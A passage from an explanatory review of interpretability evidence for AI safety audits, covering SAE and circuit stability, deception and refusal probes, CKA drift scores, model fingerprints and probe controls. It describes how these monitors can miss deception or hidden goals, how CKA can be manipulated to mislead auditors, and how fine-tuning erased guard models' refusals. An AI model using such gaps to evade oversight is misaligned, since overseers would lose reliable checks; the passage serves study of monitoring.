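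Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features must agree as the data grow if the SAEs share a training objective, the sample represents the full data, training comes close to the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The plane in the example violates only the last condition. In practice, more training helped only up to a point in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, where the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

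The design of the SAE makes a large difference, but the more stable designs tend to reconstruct less. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, where explained variance measures the quality of reconstruction and 1 is perfect:

| Type of SAE | Features active per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
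| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

One way to avoid this trade-off is to pool the features of several SAEs, keep those that recur most often, and briefly train a new SAE starting from them. The resulting SAE reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

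A less demanding change is to penalise large weights during training. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did this on Pythia-70M with three seeds in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, and the share of live features that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also switched off about 90% of the features. In one setting, the SAE went from 16,384 live features to 1,699. If the percentages apply there, the number of shared features grew from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than in the share. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

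A developer can raise a stability figure by choosing a smaller or coarser SAE, so the auditor should also ask for the number of live features and the reconstruction quality.

### Circuits found on resampled data

Researchers also describe a model's behaviour with circuits, which are small sets of connections, or edges, between the model's components that seem to produce a particular behaviour. To score an edge, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the signal on that edge with the signal from an altered prompt, and measures how much the output changes. The researcher averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the most important edges. This is slow, so most studies use a faster approximation of the scores.

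Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They used the bootstrap, which imitates a new sample by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. They drew 100 such sets, found a circuit for each, and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index across three small language models and three simple tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

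The overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) than with bootstrap samples. Bootstrap samples reuse the original prompts, but each contains only about 63% of the distinct ones, so each circuit rests on less information.

The choice of method mattered even more. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Méloux and colleagues changed how they averaged the scores and what they substituted on each edge. One version produced a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10. The two shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%. As with the SAEs that reconstructed equally well, good performance did not identify a unique set of parts.

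Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They distinguish instability, which they measured, from non-identifiability, which could be one of its causes. Some of the variation may come from small samples or from the approximation, and better methods could reduce that part. The index also treats all edges alike, so a circuit with a low index might still have stable strong edges, with most of the variation in weak ones.

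### Directions found on resampled data

The bootstrap works for probe directions too. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses one probe for each of six moral categories, such as harm or loyalty, to separate moral sentences from neutral ones. Each probe had 2,049 parameters but only 32 pairs of training sentences. Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs 200 times, refitted the probe each time, and measured the cosine between the new direction and the original one.

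In the first six layers of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine was between 0.74 and 0.80. From layer 6 on, it was above 0.80, Reblitz-Richardson's threshold for stability, with one marginal exception. The probes were accurate almost everywhere, including in the early layers. With so few examples in so many dimensions, many different directions separate the two groups, so a probe's direction can change while its accuracy stays the same.

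Two resampled directions that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the original can differ more from each other than from the original. If they depart from it in unrelated ways, the cosine between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This may not matter if the auditor only uses the probe's classifications, but it does if the developer cites the direction itself, for example by claiming that "deception" and "role play" point in different directions inside the model.

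Changing the seed can create a false finding. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the angles between the six directions over 37 checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). In an early analysis that did not fix the probe's seed, the average cosine of these angles jumped between two levels, with spikes at every 5,000th training step. The pattern disappeared in a rerun with one fixed seed. Fixing the seed makes the curve repeatable, but to test whether it is reproducible, an auditor should repeat the analysis with several fixed seeds.

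### When the parts differ but the sum agrees

A combination of many parts can be more stable than the list of parts that go into it. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of SAE features in different layers that are active together and point in similar directions. They keep the pairs that are more common in, say, toxic text than in harmless text. For each layer, they then average the decoder vectors of the features in those pairs. Adding a multiple of this average to the activations changes the model's behaviour.

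Two lists of features can overlap only moderately while their average vectors nearly coincide. Suppose two analyses each select 20 features in a layer and agree on 15 of them, so 25 features appear in at least one list and the Jaccard index is 0.6. If all the features are perpendicular, the two averages have a cosine of 0.75. But features that researchers select for the same behaviour may well point in somewhat similar directions. If any two different features have a cosine of 0.2, the cosine between the averages rises to 0.96.

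That high cosine needs a comparison before it counts as evidence. Under the same assumption, two lists with no features in common would give averages with a cosine of 0.83, because averaging preserves whatever all the features share. What they share may be related to toxicity, or it may be common to most features in the layer. An auditor can check by averaging randomly chosen features from the same layer and computing the same cosine. A stronger test is to add each vector to the model and see whether both change its behaviour by the same amount.

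### Retrained and updated models

Researchers can't directly compare directions from two separately trained models, because the numbers in an activation have no fixed order. Swapping two positions throughout a model and adjusting the weights to match would leave its answers unchanged, but a probe fitted before the swap would read the wrong numbers. So researchers have to fit a new probe to each model and compare something that doesn't depend on the order, such as the angles between several directions or the effect of removing them.

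Reblitz-Richardson compared the average cosine between the six moral directions in two models from the same laboratory with different architectures. Across layers, it ranged from 0.216 to 0.274 in OLMo-2 1B and from 0.219 to 0.287 in OLMoE. This agreement is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one training run of each design, and a developer making a claim about a training method needs several runs of the same design. Ghosh and colleagues cite a similar result for SAEs by Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by the features resemble each other even across different language models.

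Auditors will more often meet an updated model, which starts from the old weights and keeps the old order of internal dimensions. The saved probe still runs on it, but the direction may have moved. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a narrow kind of bad example to cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also behaves badly in many other situations. At one layer, the cosine between the probe directions before and after fine-tuning was only about 0.58. The direction moved little when the model was instead fine-tuned to speak as a historical figure.

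Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model and rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After the fine-tuning that caused misalignment, false statements such as denials of historical atrocities scored 0.28 higher on average. The rise was as large or larger with the original model's probe, even though the direction had rotated substantially.

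An auditor can't tell from a shift in average scores whether a saved probe still works at its old threshold, because the shift is weak evidence of how many transcripts cross that threshold. To check, the auditor can run the saved probe and a newly fitted one on the same labelled transcripts from the updated model. If the saved probe misses deceptive transcripts that the new one catches, the direction has moved and the old threshold no longer supports the claim that the probe works.

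### What to cite when the feature does not return

An auditor can still use an unstable "hidden goal" feature as a lead. If it helps the auditor find conversations in which the model pursues a concealed aim, it doesn't matter that the auditor would have found them through a different feature in another SAE. This use is consistent with Barez and colleagues' recommendation to describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

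The feature's inactivity is weak support for the claim that the model has no hidden goal. The developer could strengthen this evidence by training several SAEs and collecting from each all the features that respond to transcripts from a model with a known hidden goal. It could then report how strongly the audited model's activations lie in the subspace these features span, and how much this figure varies between seeds. The subspace should be as small as the results allow, because the whole activation space contains every activation, whatever the seed or the model's behavior. A subspace that covers 60% of the dimensions is not much better, so the developer should also report the figure for a random subspace of the same size.

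## Similarity and drift scores, and whether they track safety

Retesting a probe after every update requires labelled transcripts. To avoid this, the developer in the running example might report to the auditor a CKA of 0.99 between the old and new versions of the model, and conclude that the old probe results still apply. That follows only if any change that matters for safety would noticeably lower the score.

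### How CKA compares two models

An auditor runs the same inputs through both models and records one activation vector per input. The first model's vectors become the rows of a table X, and the second's become the rows of a table Y. The auditor then subtracts each column's average from its entries. The two tables must have the same number of rows, but they can have different numbers of columns.

Separately trained models don't share an order of dimensions, so CKA compares relations between inputs instead of single entries. For two inputs i and j, the product x_i·x_j measures how alike their activations are in the first model, and y_i·y_j does the same for the second. List these products for all pairs of inputs, once for each model, and CKA is the cosine between the two lists. Its numerator is

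Σ_ij (x_i·x_j)(y_i·y_j) = Σ_ab (Σ_i x_ia y_ib)²

where the right-hand side has the same terms grouped by columns a and b. That is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. Write ||M|| for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The same regrouping shows that the lengths of the two lists are ||XᵀX|| and ||YᵀY||, so

CKA = ||YᵀX||² / (||XᵀX|| · ||YᵀY||).

This is linear CKA, the version that nearly everyone uses.

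Suppose X has only two columns, which are independent and orthogonal. The squared entries of the large column sum to 100 and those of the small column sum to 1. The sign of the small column distinguishes deceptive inputs from honest ones. Y contains only the large column. Then YᵀX has the entries 100 and 0, so the numerator is 10,000. In the denominator, ||XᵀX|| = √(100² + 1²) ≈ 100.005 and ||YᵀY|| = 100, so CKA is about 0.99995. Yet a linear probe that classifies the inputs perfectly on X does no better than chance on Y.

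### Three other scores, and what each one ignores

Procrustes distance measures how well one table fits onto the other after the best possible rotation or reflection:

d = min over R of ||Y − XR||²

Researchers usually scale both tables to norm 1 first, so d lies between 0 and 2. In the example, with a column of zeros added to Y, d is 0.0099. As a share of its range, that is about 100 times the change in CKA, but still only half a percent.

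Nearest-neighbour overlap considers only which inputs lie close together. For each input, the auditor lists the ten closest other inputs in each model, divides the number that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either, and averages the result over all inputs. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, start from a related measure that needs no list length. It takes each input's nearest neighbour in model A and looks up that neighbour's rank in model B:

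Δ(A→B) = 2 · (average rank in B) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of inputs. With 101 inputs and an average rank of 5, Δ is 0.1. A value near 1 means that closeness in A carries no information about closeness in B.

A neighbour measure would detect the loss in the worked example, given enough inputs. With 1,000 inputs and normally distributed columns, dropping the small column would replace more than half of a typical input's ten nearest neighbours, because inputs with nearly the same value in the large column often differ in the small one.

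The cosine between two models' refusal directions is a narrower measure. To find each model's direction, researchers average its activations over harmful prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The comparison makes sense only when one model descends from the other or both share an ancestor.

| Score | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
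| Linear CKA | Similarity of every pair of inputs | Rotation, overall scale, constant shifts |
| Procrustes distance, scaled | Activations after the best rotation | Rotation, overall scale, constant shifts |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which inputs lie closest together | Rotation, overall scale, constant shifts, and any movement that leaves the neighbours the same |
| Cosine of refusal directions | One direction per model | How far activations lie along that direction, and everything outside it |

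*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), explains that a score should ignore exactly the changes that don't matter for the purpose at hand. CKA ignores rotation, which is reasonable when comparing separately trained models because a later layer can undo it. This is a defect when checking the developer's claim, because CKA would stay at exactly 1 even after a rotation that made the saved probe useless.

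### Small components can matter

CKA missed the loss in the worked example because it weights each column by the fourth power of its length, which gave the large column 10,000 times the weight of the small one. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found that CKA similarly missed damage to BERT, an early language model. They split BERT's activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then deleted the components one at a time, starting with the smallest, and tracked the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of film reviews. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the intact model exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different seeds.

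| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance by the time CKA detected a change. Projection-weighted CCA, which searches for the directions in two models that correlate best, was the most sensitive of the three measures but also the least specific. It gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two BERT models with different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model.

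In such an experiment, which Ding and colleagues call a "counter-audit", researchers collect models known to behave differently and check whether the tool detects the difference. Their harder tests measured whether distances on ordinary inputs predict how differently two models handle unusual ones. Among 100 models fine-tuned from the same BERT, the rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes distance. Among models whose pretraining seeds also differed, it was between 0.03 and 0.24 for all three measures on two language tests. The second result is discouraging for safety work because the failures of interest often occur on inputs unlike those in the test set.

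### Too few inputs push CKA towards 1

The list of products behind CKA includes each input's product with itself. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the products between different inputs are close to zero while the self-products are large. Two models can then have nearly identical lists without having anything in common. For random, unrelated data with N inputs and P dimensions in each model, an approximation given by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, simplifies to

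CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

With 64 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the bias is 0.98. Getting it below 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. Real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but an auditor can't tell how much smaller without checking.

A corrected version, debiased CKA, removes the contribution of the self-products. It runs from −1 to 1 and averages about 0 for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose towards its maximum as the number of columns increased, while debiased CKA stayed near 0.

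They also recommend a shuffled control, which pairs each input's activation from one model with a different input's activation from the other. This should remove any similarity due to the inputs. When they compared image-recognition networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA was as high for shuffled pairs as for correct ones, so it reflected nothing about the images. An auditor of a language model can increase N by recording many tokens per transcript, but tokens from the same transcript resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens from ten transcripts provide far less information than 10,000 separate transcripts.

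### The measures disagree

Choosing a different measure doesn't solve the problem, because none is best at everything. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on models with known differences, such as training on wrong labels or on data with a planted clue to the label. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for models trained on graphs.

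Even for language, where it ranks first, some of its results are weak. One test on BERT scored the measures on how well they grouped models by how much the models had learned to rely on a planted giveaway. CKA scored 0.38, where 1 is perfect, and neighbour overlap scored 0.64. Scores can also depend on how the data is prepared. Two of the measures are Procrustes distances that differ only in whether the tables are first scaled to norm 1. The scaled version scored 0.49 at separating BERT models by how many wrong labels they had trained on, while the unscaled version scored 0.86. An audit report that gives a Procrustes distance therefore needs to specify whether the tables were scaled.

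*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proposes a newer score, which measures the stability of a single model's representations. To compute it, Raju splits the dimensions of the model's activations into two random halves, computes the distances between all pairs of inputs in each half, and correlates the two rankings of those distances. A high score means that the pattern of distances does not depend on a few dimensions. Raju reports a correlation of about zero between this score and CKA over 2,463 combinations of models and transformations, and concludes that stability and similarity are distinct. But the overall correlation depends on the mix of cases, since it was 0.76 where Raju had applied random transformations and −0.47 where the activations had been compressed.

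In a follow-up, *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) compared 23 base models with versions that their developers had trained further to follow instructions. The average change was 25.1% by Raju's score and 12.9% by CKA, which the paper presents as nearly double the sensitivity. But the two percentages are on different scales, so the larger one doesn't show that Raju's score is more sensitive. For this comparison, Raju correlated the distances in one model with those in the other, which makes the score an ordinary similarity measure and not a test of one model's internal stability.

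Raju's score, Procrustes distance and CKA detected drift from small changes to the weights almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.990, 0.988 and 0.987. They differed more in false alarms. When accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, Procrustes distance raised an alarm 44% of the time, compared with 7.3% for CKA and for Raju's score. Raju attributes this to noise in the many small components. CKA was insensitive to these same components in Ding and colleagues' experiment, so a measure that responds to them is more sensitive but also raises more false alarms. In all of these tests, accuracy meant accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences, and none of them measured safety.

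### What to compare a score with

Whether a similarity score of 0.99 is high depends on what other pairs of models would score on the same inputs, so the auditor needs a reference distribution of scores from many pairs whose relationship is known.

Repeated runs of one model give the noise floor. In Khatri's BF16 reruns, the median CKA at the 20th generated token was only 0.64, so a score of 0.64 at that token would not be evidence of an update. Ding and colleagues used the other extreme as their reference, models retrained from other seeds. An update starts from the old weights, so even a harmful one will usually stay much closer to the old model than a retrained model would.

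The best reference for judging an update's similarity score is a set of harmless fine-tunes. The developer fine-tunes the old model on various ordinary datasets, confirms with behavioural tests that each result is still safe, and scores each one against the original. With 19 of these fine-tunes, a harmless update of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest, so flagging any update that scores below all 19 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. A rate of 1% would take 99 fine-tunes. The developer also needs to score some updates that are known to have damaged safety, to check whether the score falls for those.

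An auditor can't borrow the reference from another family of models. Umar and Laio trained pairs of small networks on separate samples of the same task and found that their similarity depended on how noisy the data were and how many examples there were. For a two-layer linear network they derive the correlation ρ between what the two networks learn. Write α for the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and SNR for the signal-to-noise ratio of the data. Then

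ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1, and ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1.

With an SNR of 1, ρ is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to 0 as α approaches 1, and rises to 0.5 at α = 2. More data can thus make two networks less alike before it makes them more alike. Umar and Laio saw a similar dip in nonlinear networks trained on real data, and found that networks that generalised better were not necessarily more similar. The exact figures won't apply to large language models, but there is little reason to expect one normal level of similarity for all of them.

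These scores reflect only the inputs used to compute them. If an update changed the model's behaviour only on prompts containing a certain phrase, and none of those inputs contained it, all the scores could still be perfect.

### Does drift predict a loss of safety?

The best evidence that these scores can track safety comes from guard models, classifiers that screen requests before they reach another AI system. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples, then repeated the training with an added penalty designed to protect safety. For each version, they counted refusals on 20 harmful prompts and computed CKA with the original model at the last layer. They also measured "safety drift", how far activations moved within a 32-dimensional subspace chosen to separate harmful from harmless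 prompts. Drift is in the units of the activations, so its values are only roughly comparable between models.

| Guard model | Version | Refusals out of 20 | Safety drift | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | original | 17 | 0 | 1.00 |
| | fine-tuned | 0 | 48.64 | 0.00 |
| | fine-tuned with penalty | 15 | 30.44 | 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | original | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| | fine-tuned | 3 | 45.99 | 0.83 |
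| | fine-tuned with penalty | 5 | 38.00 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | original | 7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| | fine-tuned | 1 | 17.21 | 0.83 |
| | fine-tuned with penalty | 4 | 17.17 | 0.86 |

In Granite Guardian, CKA and refusals collapsed together and recovered together, so Hossain and colleagues recommend monitoring CKA during fine-tuning as an early warning. But the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was also 0.00, and so was the cosine between the new activations and the old ones. A model that had lost its safety training might produce these figures, but so would software that stored zeros in place of the activations. An auditor would have to rule out a numerical fault, like the overflow that spoiled one of Khatri's configurations, before counting this case as evidence that CKA tracks safety.

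Results from the other two guards don't support the recommendation. After ordinary fine-tuning, both had a CKA of 0.83, but LlamaGuard-3 refused slightly more often than before and WildGuard refused much less often. Total drift is no more reliable, because a model can lose much of its safety while its activations change comparatively little.

The refusal rates and the CKA scores are both rough measurements. The refusal test used only 20 prompts, so each one changes the rate by five percentage points. It also looked for explicit refusals, and the original LlamaGuard-3 gave neither a refusal nor harmful content on 18 of the prompts, perhaps because a classifier normally answers with a label. A larger test does support WildGuard's decline, with the success rate of attacks rising from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. CKA was calculated from 64 inputs, and the two larger guards have 4,096 dimensions.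 With those numbers, the formula above gives 0.98 for unrelated random data. Unless the calculation corrected for this bias, there is no way to tell whether 0.83 is high or low.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) studied a wider range of models, using fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen published by others. The cosine between each model's refusal direction and the original model's ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the small Llama models and from 0.71 to 0.98 among the small Qwen models. They compared this cosine with the model's average drop across four scores: resistance to harmful requests, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability. The association was weak. Two Qwen models with cosines close to 1 had lost 13.8 and 10.1 points.

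This is weaker evidence about safety than it first appears, because only one of the two Qwen models became less safe. DynaGuard's resistance to harmful requests rose by half a point. Its losses came mainly from refusing harmless questions and from lower general ability, which a refusal direction wouldn't be expected to track. Sushi-Coder is a counterexample, because its resistance to harmful requests fell by 13.5 points even though its refusal direction had barely turned. This can happen because the cosine doesn't measure how far harmful prompts push the activations along the direction, or whether later layers still act on it. Han and Takahashi treat the cosine as background information and do not use it to decide whether a model is fit to deploy.

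The developer therefore can't use a CKA of 0.99 to justify applying the old probe results to the new version. A high score is also not a reason to do less testing, though a drop well outside the reference distribution would be a good reason to test the new version more thoroughly.

### Same model, derived model or different model

Similarity scores are better suited to claims about identity, such as whether the model behind a service is the one that was tested, a modified version of it, or an unrelated model.

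To check that two models are the same, the auditor should compare activations number by number on stored tokens, without allowing for rotation or scale. In Khatri's experiment, reruns of one model in BF16 differed by about 1% at the prompt, so a 10% difference under the same settings would suggest different weights or software. CKA is too insensitive for this check. In the worked example, it is 0.99995 even though the activations differ by about 10% in length.

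That insensitivity is useful when an auditor asks whether one model derives from another. Someone who copies a model can disguise it by reordering its internal dimensions, but this doesn't affect CKA. Light fine-tuning may change small components that matter for behaviour while leaving the large ones mostly intact. REEF, a method published in 2024, uses CKA's insensitivity to such changes to detect copies. It computes CKA between a suspect model and the original on the same inputs, and treats a high score as a sign that the suspect was derived from the original. Researchers call representations used to identify a model in this way a representation fingerprint.

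A fingerprint can wrongly match two unrelated models. According to Murphy and colleagues, CKA became popular partly because it finds similarities between networks trained from different seeds. Independent models can therefore score well above zero, and using too few inputs raises all scores further. A fingerprint can also miss a derived model. In Raju's comparison of base models and their instruction-following versions, an average change of 12.9% corresponds to a CKA of about 0.87. If unrelated models reached 0.9 on the same inputs, no threshold would separate the two groups cleanly. The fine-tuned Granite Guardian has a CKA of 0.00 with its original, so unless that figure is an error, the two would count as unrelated at any threshold. The refusal direction would also make a poor fingerprint, because the cosine between the directions of two models in the same Llama family is 0.18.

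An auditor has to estimate both error rates from pairs of models with a known history, and small samples give imprecise estimates. Even with no false match in 30 unrelated pairs, the true false-match rate could be almost 10%. Pairs that share a model are not independent, which increases the uncertainty. Rates measured on ordinary fine-tunes also don't apply when a developer wants to deceive the auditor. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Davari and colleagues in which targeted changes raised or lowered CKA at will without altering what the network did.

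The earlier results apply to the served model if it is the one the auditor tested. The auditor has to repeat the safety tests if the served model only derives from that one, since 2,000 harmless examples were enough to change how often the guard models refused.

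## How much the result depends on the choice of probe

The developer's 0.97 comes from one probe. Other engineers could train a probe on the same model, test it on the same transcripts and get a different number, because they might choose a different layer, tokens, form of probe, penalty on its weights, training examples or threshold. An auditor needs to know how much each choice changes the result, and how many combinations the developer tried before settling on this one.

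### The instructions used in training

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learns from a training contrast, a pair of instructions that differ in the property of interest. In the default pair, one instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person doing so. The model processes the same short factual statement after each instruction, and logistic regression learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true.

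They varied the instruction pair, the layer, the set of facts and the tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

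These shares depend on which options the researchers tried. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs but compared only three layers on Gemma (20, 25 and 31). Testing an early layer, where the model has done little processing of the instruction, might have raised the share attributed to the choice of layer. Still, a developer that describes its probe without giving the instruction pair has probably left out the choice that most affected the result.

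With the default pair, the average AUROC on Gemma over ten test sets was 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on 150 separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but the gain varied widely between sets. On a test set that pressures the model to contradict facts it has learned, AUROC rose from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. On a set of straightforward lies, it rose from 0.984 to 0.985.

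The 0.797 is somewhat inflated because Natarajan and colleagues chose each best probe on the same data they used to score it. To check whether these probes came out on top by chance, they randomly split each test set in half. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance among 16 probes. So the instruction pairs differ in quality, but a single test set is often not enough to identify the best one.

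### Layer, tokens, form, penalty and threshold

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a probe at layer 25 may read information that the model had not yet computed at layer 10. Later layers can also make that information harder to read.

The rule for combining token scores determines how visible a brief lie is. If 20 tokens in a 2,000-token transcript each score 5 and the rest score 0, the maximum is 5 but the average is 0.05. Averaging can also improve a probe's results for one property and worsen them for another. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, used linear probes to read the positions of objects from the image model DINOv3. Averaging over all parts of the image, instead of using the model's summary vector, raised the share of variance explained (R²) from 0.87 to 0.91 for animals, which were small, but lowered it from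 0.89 to 0.77 for people.

A nonlinear probe can use combinations of activations that a linear one can't. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (*Beyond Linear Probes*, 2025) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and added terms that multiply activations together. On some models, this improved accuracy by up to 10% for particular categories of harm, so an auditor should not expect the same gain everywhere.

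Regularization, a penalty on large weights in a probe, makes it harder for the probe to use directions in which activations vary little, because reading them requires large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues applied their probes to an untrained copy of DINOv3. The average R² was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with one tuned by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held back from training. A comparison between two models can therefore change considerably if the same penalty suits one better than the other.

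Changing the threshold changes which transcripts the probe flags, but not what it measures. Loosening it raised the recall of Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe from 18.9% to 100%. The developer must also estimate the threshold from a limited sample. If it uses the highest score among 100 honest transcripts, about 1% of new honest transcripts will exceed the threshold on average, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that more than 3% will (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

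### Weak probes can miss, strong probes can learn

Suppose one entry of an activation is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and another is +1 if the model affirms the statement and −1 if it denies it. The model lies when the signs differ. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe on these two numbers has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever its weights, but a probe that multiplies them can identify every lie.

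Something similar can happen in a trained network. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output layer with a small neural network. The model answered about 95% of validation problems correctly, but a linear probe on the same activations was right on only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

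A more powerful probe avoids this failure but can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A large neural network might recover the conversation from the activations and learn to recognise lies from it, so a high AUROC would be weak evidence that the audited model represents deception.

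### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's answer is to give the probe a second task that has nothing to do with the property. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it in all contexts. The only way to learn these tags is to identify the word and memorise its tag. They define

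selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network could have achieved much more of its accuracy by memorising. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, a popular regularization method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help, and selectivity fell slightly to 4.1.

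Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there, rather than because that layer represents parts of speech better.

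Barez and colleagues interpret low selectivity as leaving open whether the probe used the intended property. It doesn't prove that the probe memorised the real task. The control score also depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, the prompt-based probe learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

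A control task for deception has to match the shortcut that the auditor suspects. If the transcripts come from 20 scenarios, the developer could give each scenario a random label and see how well the probe learns to recognise scenarios. A stricter control shuffles the real labels within each scenario. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control on probes that might exploit a token's position in a model's written reasoning. When the researchers shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, all 50 probes in the main analysis still did better on the real labels. The average AUROC advantage was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone could not explain the results.

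### Description length

Two probes may reach the same accuracy, one after 100 training examples and the other after 100,000. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that captures this difference. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a better probe makes the message shorter.

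At first they have no probe, so Alice sends a small block of labels at full cost. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given to the next block by a probe trained on the first i blocks.

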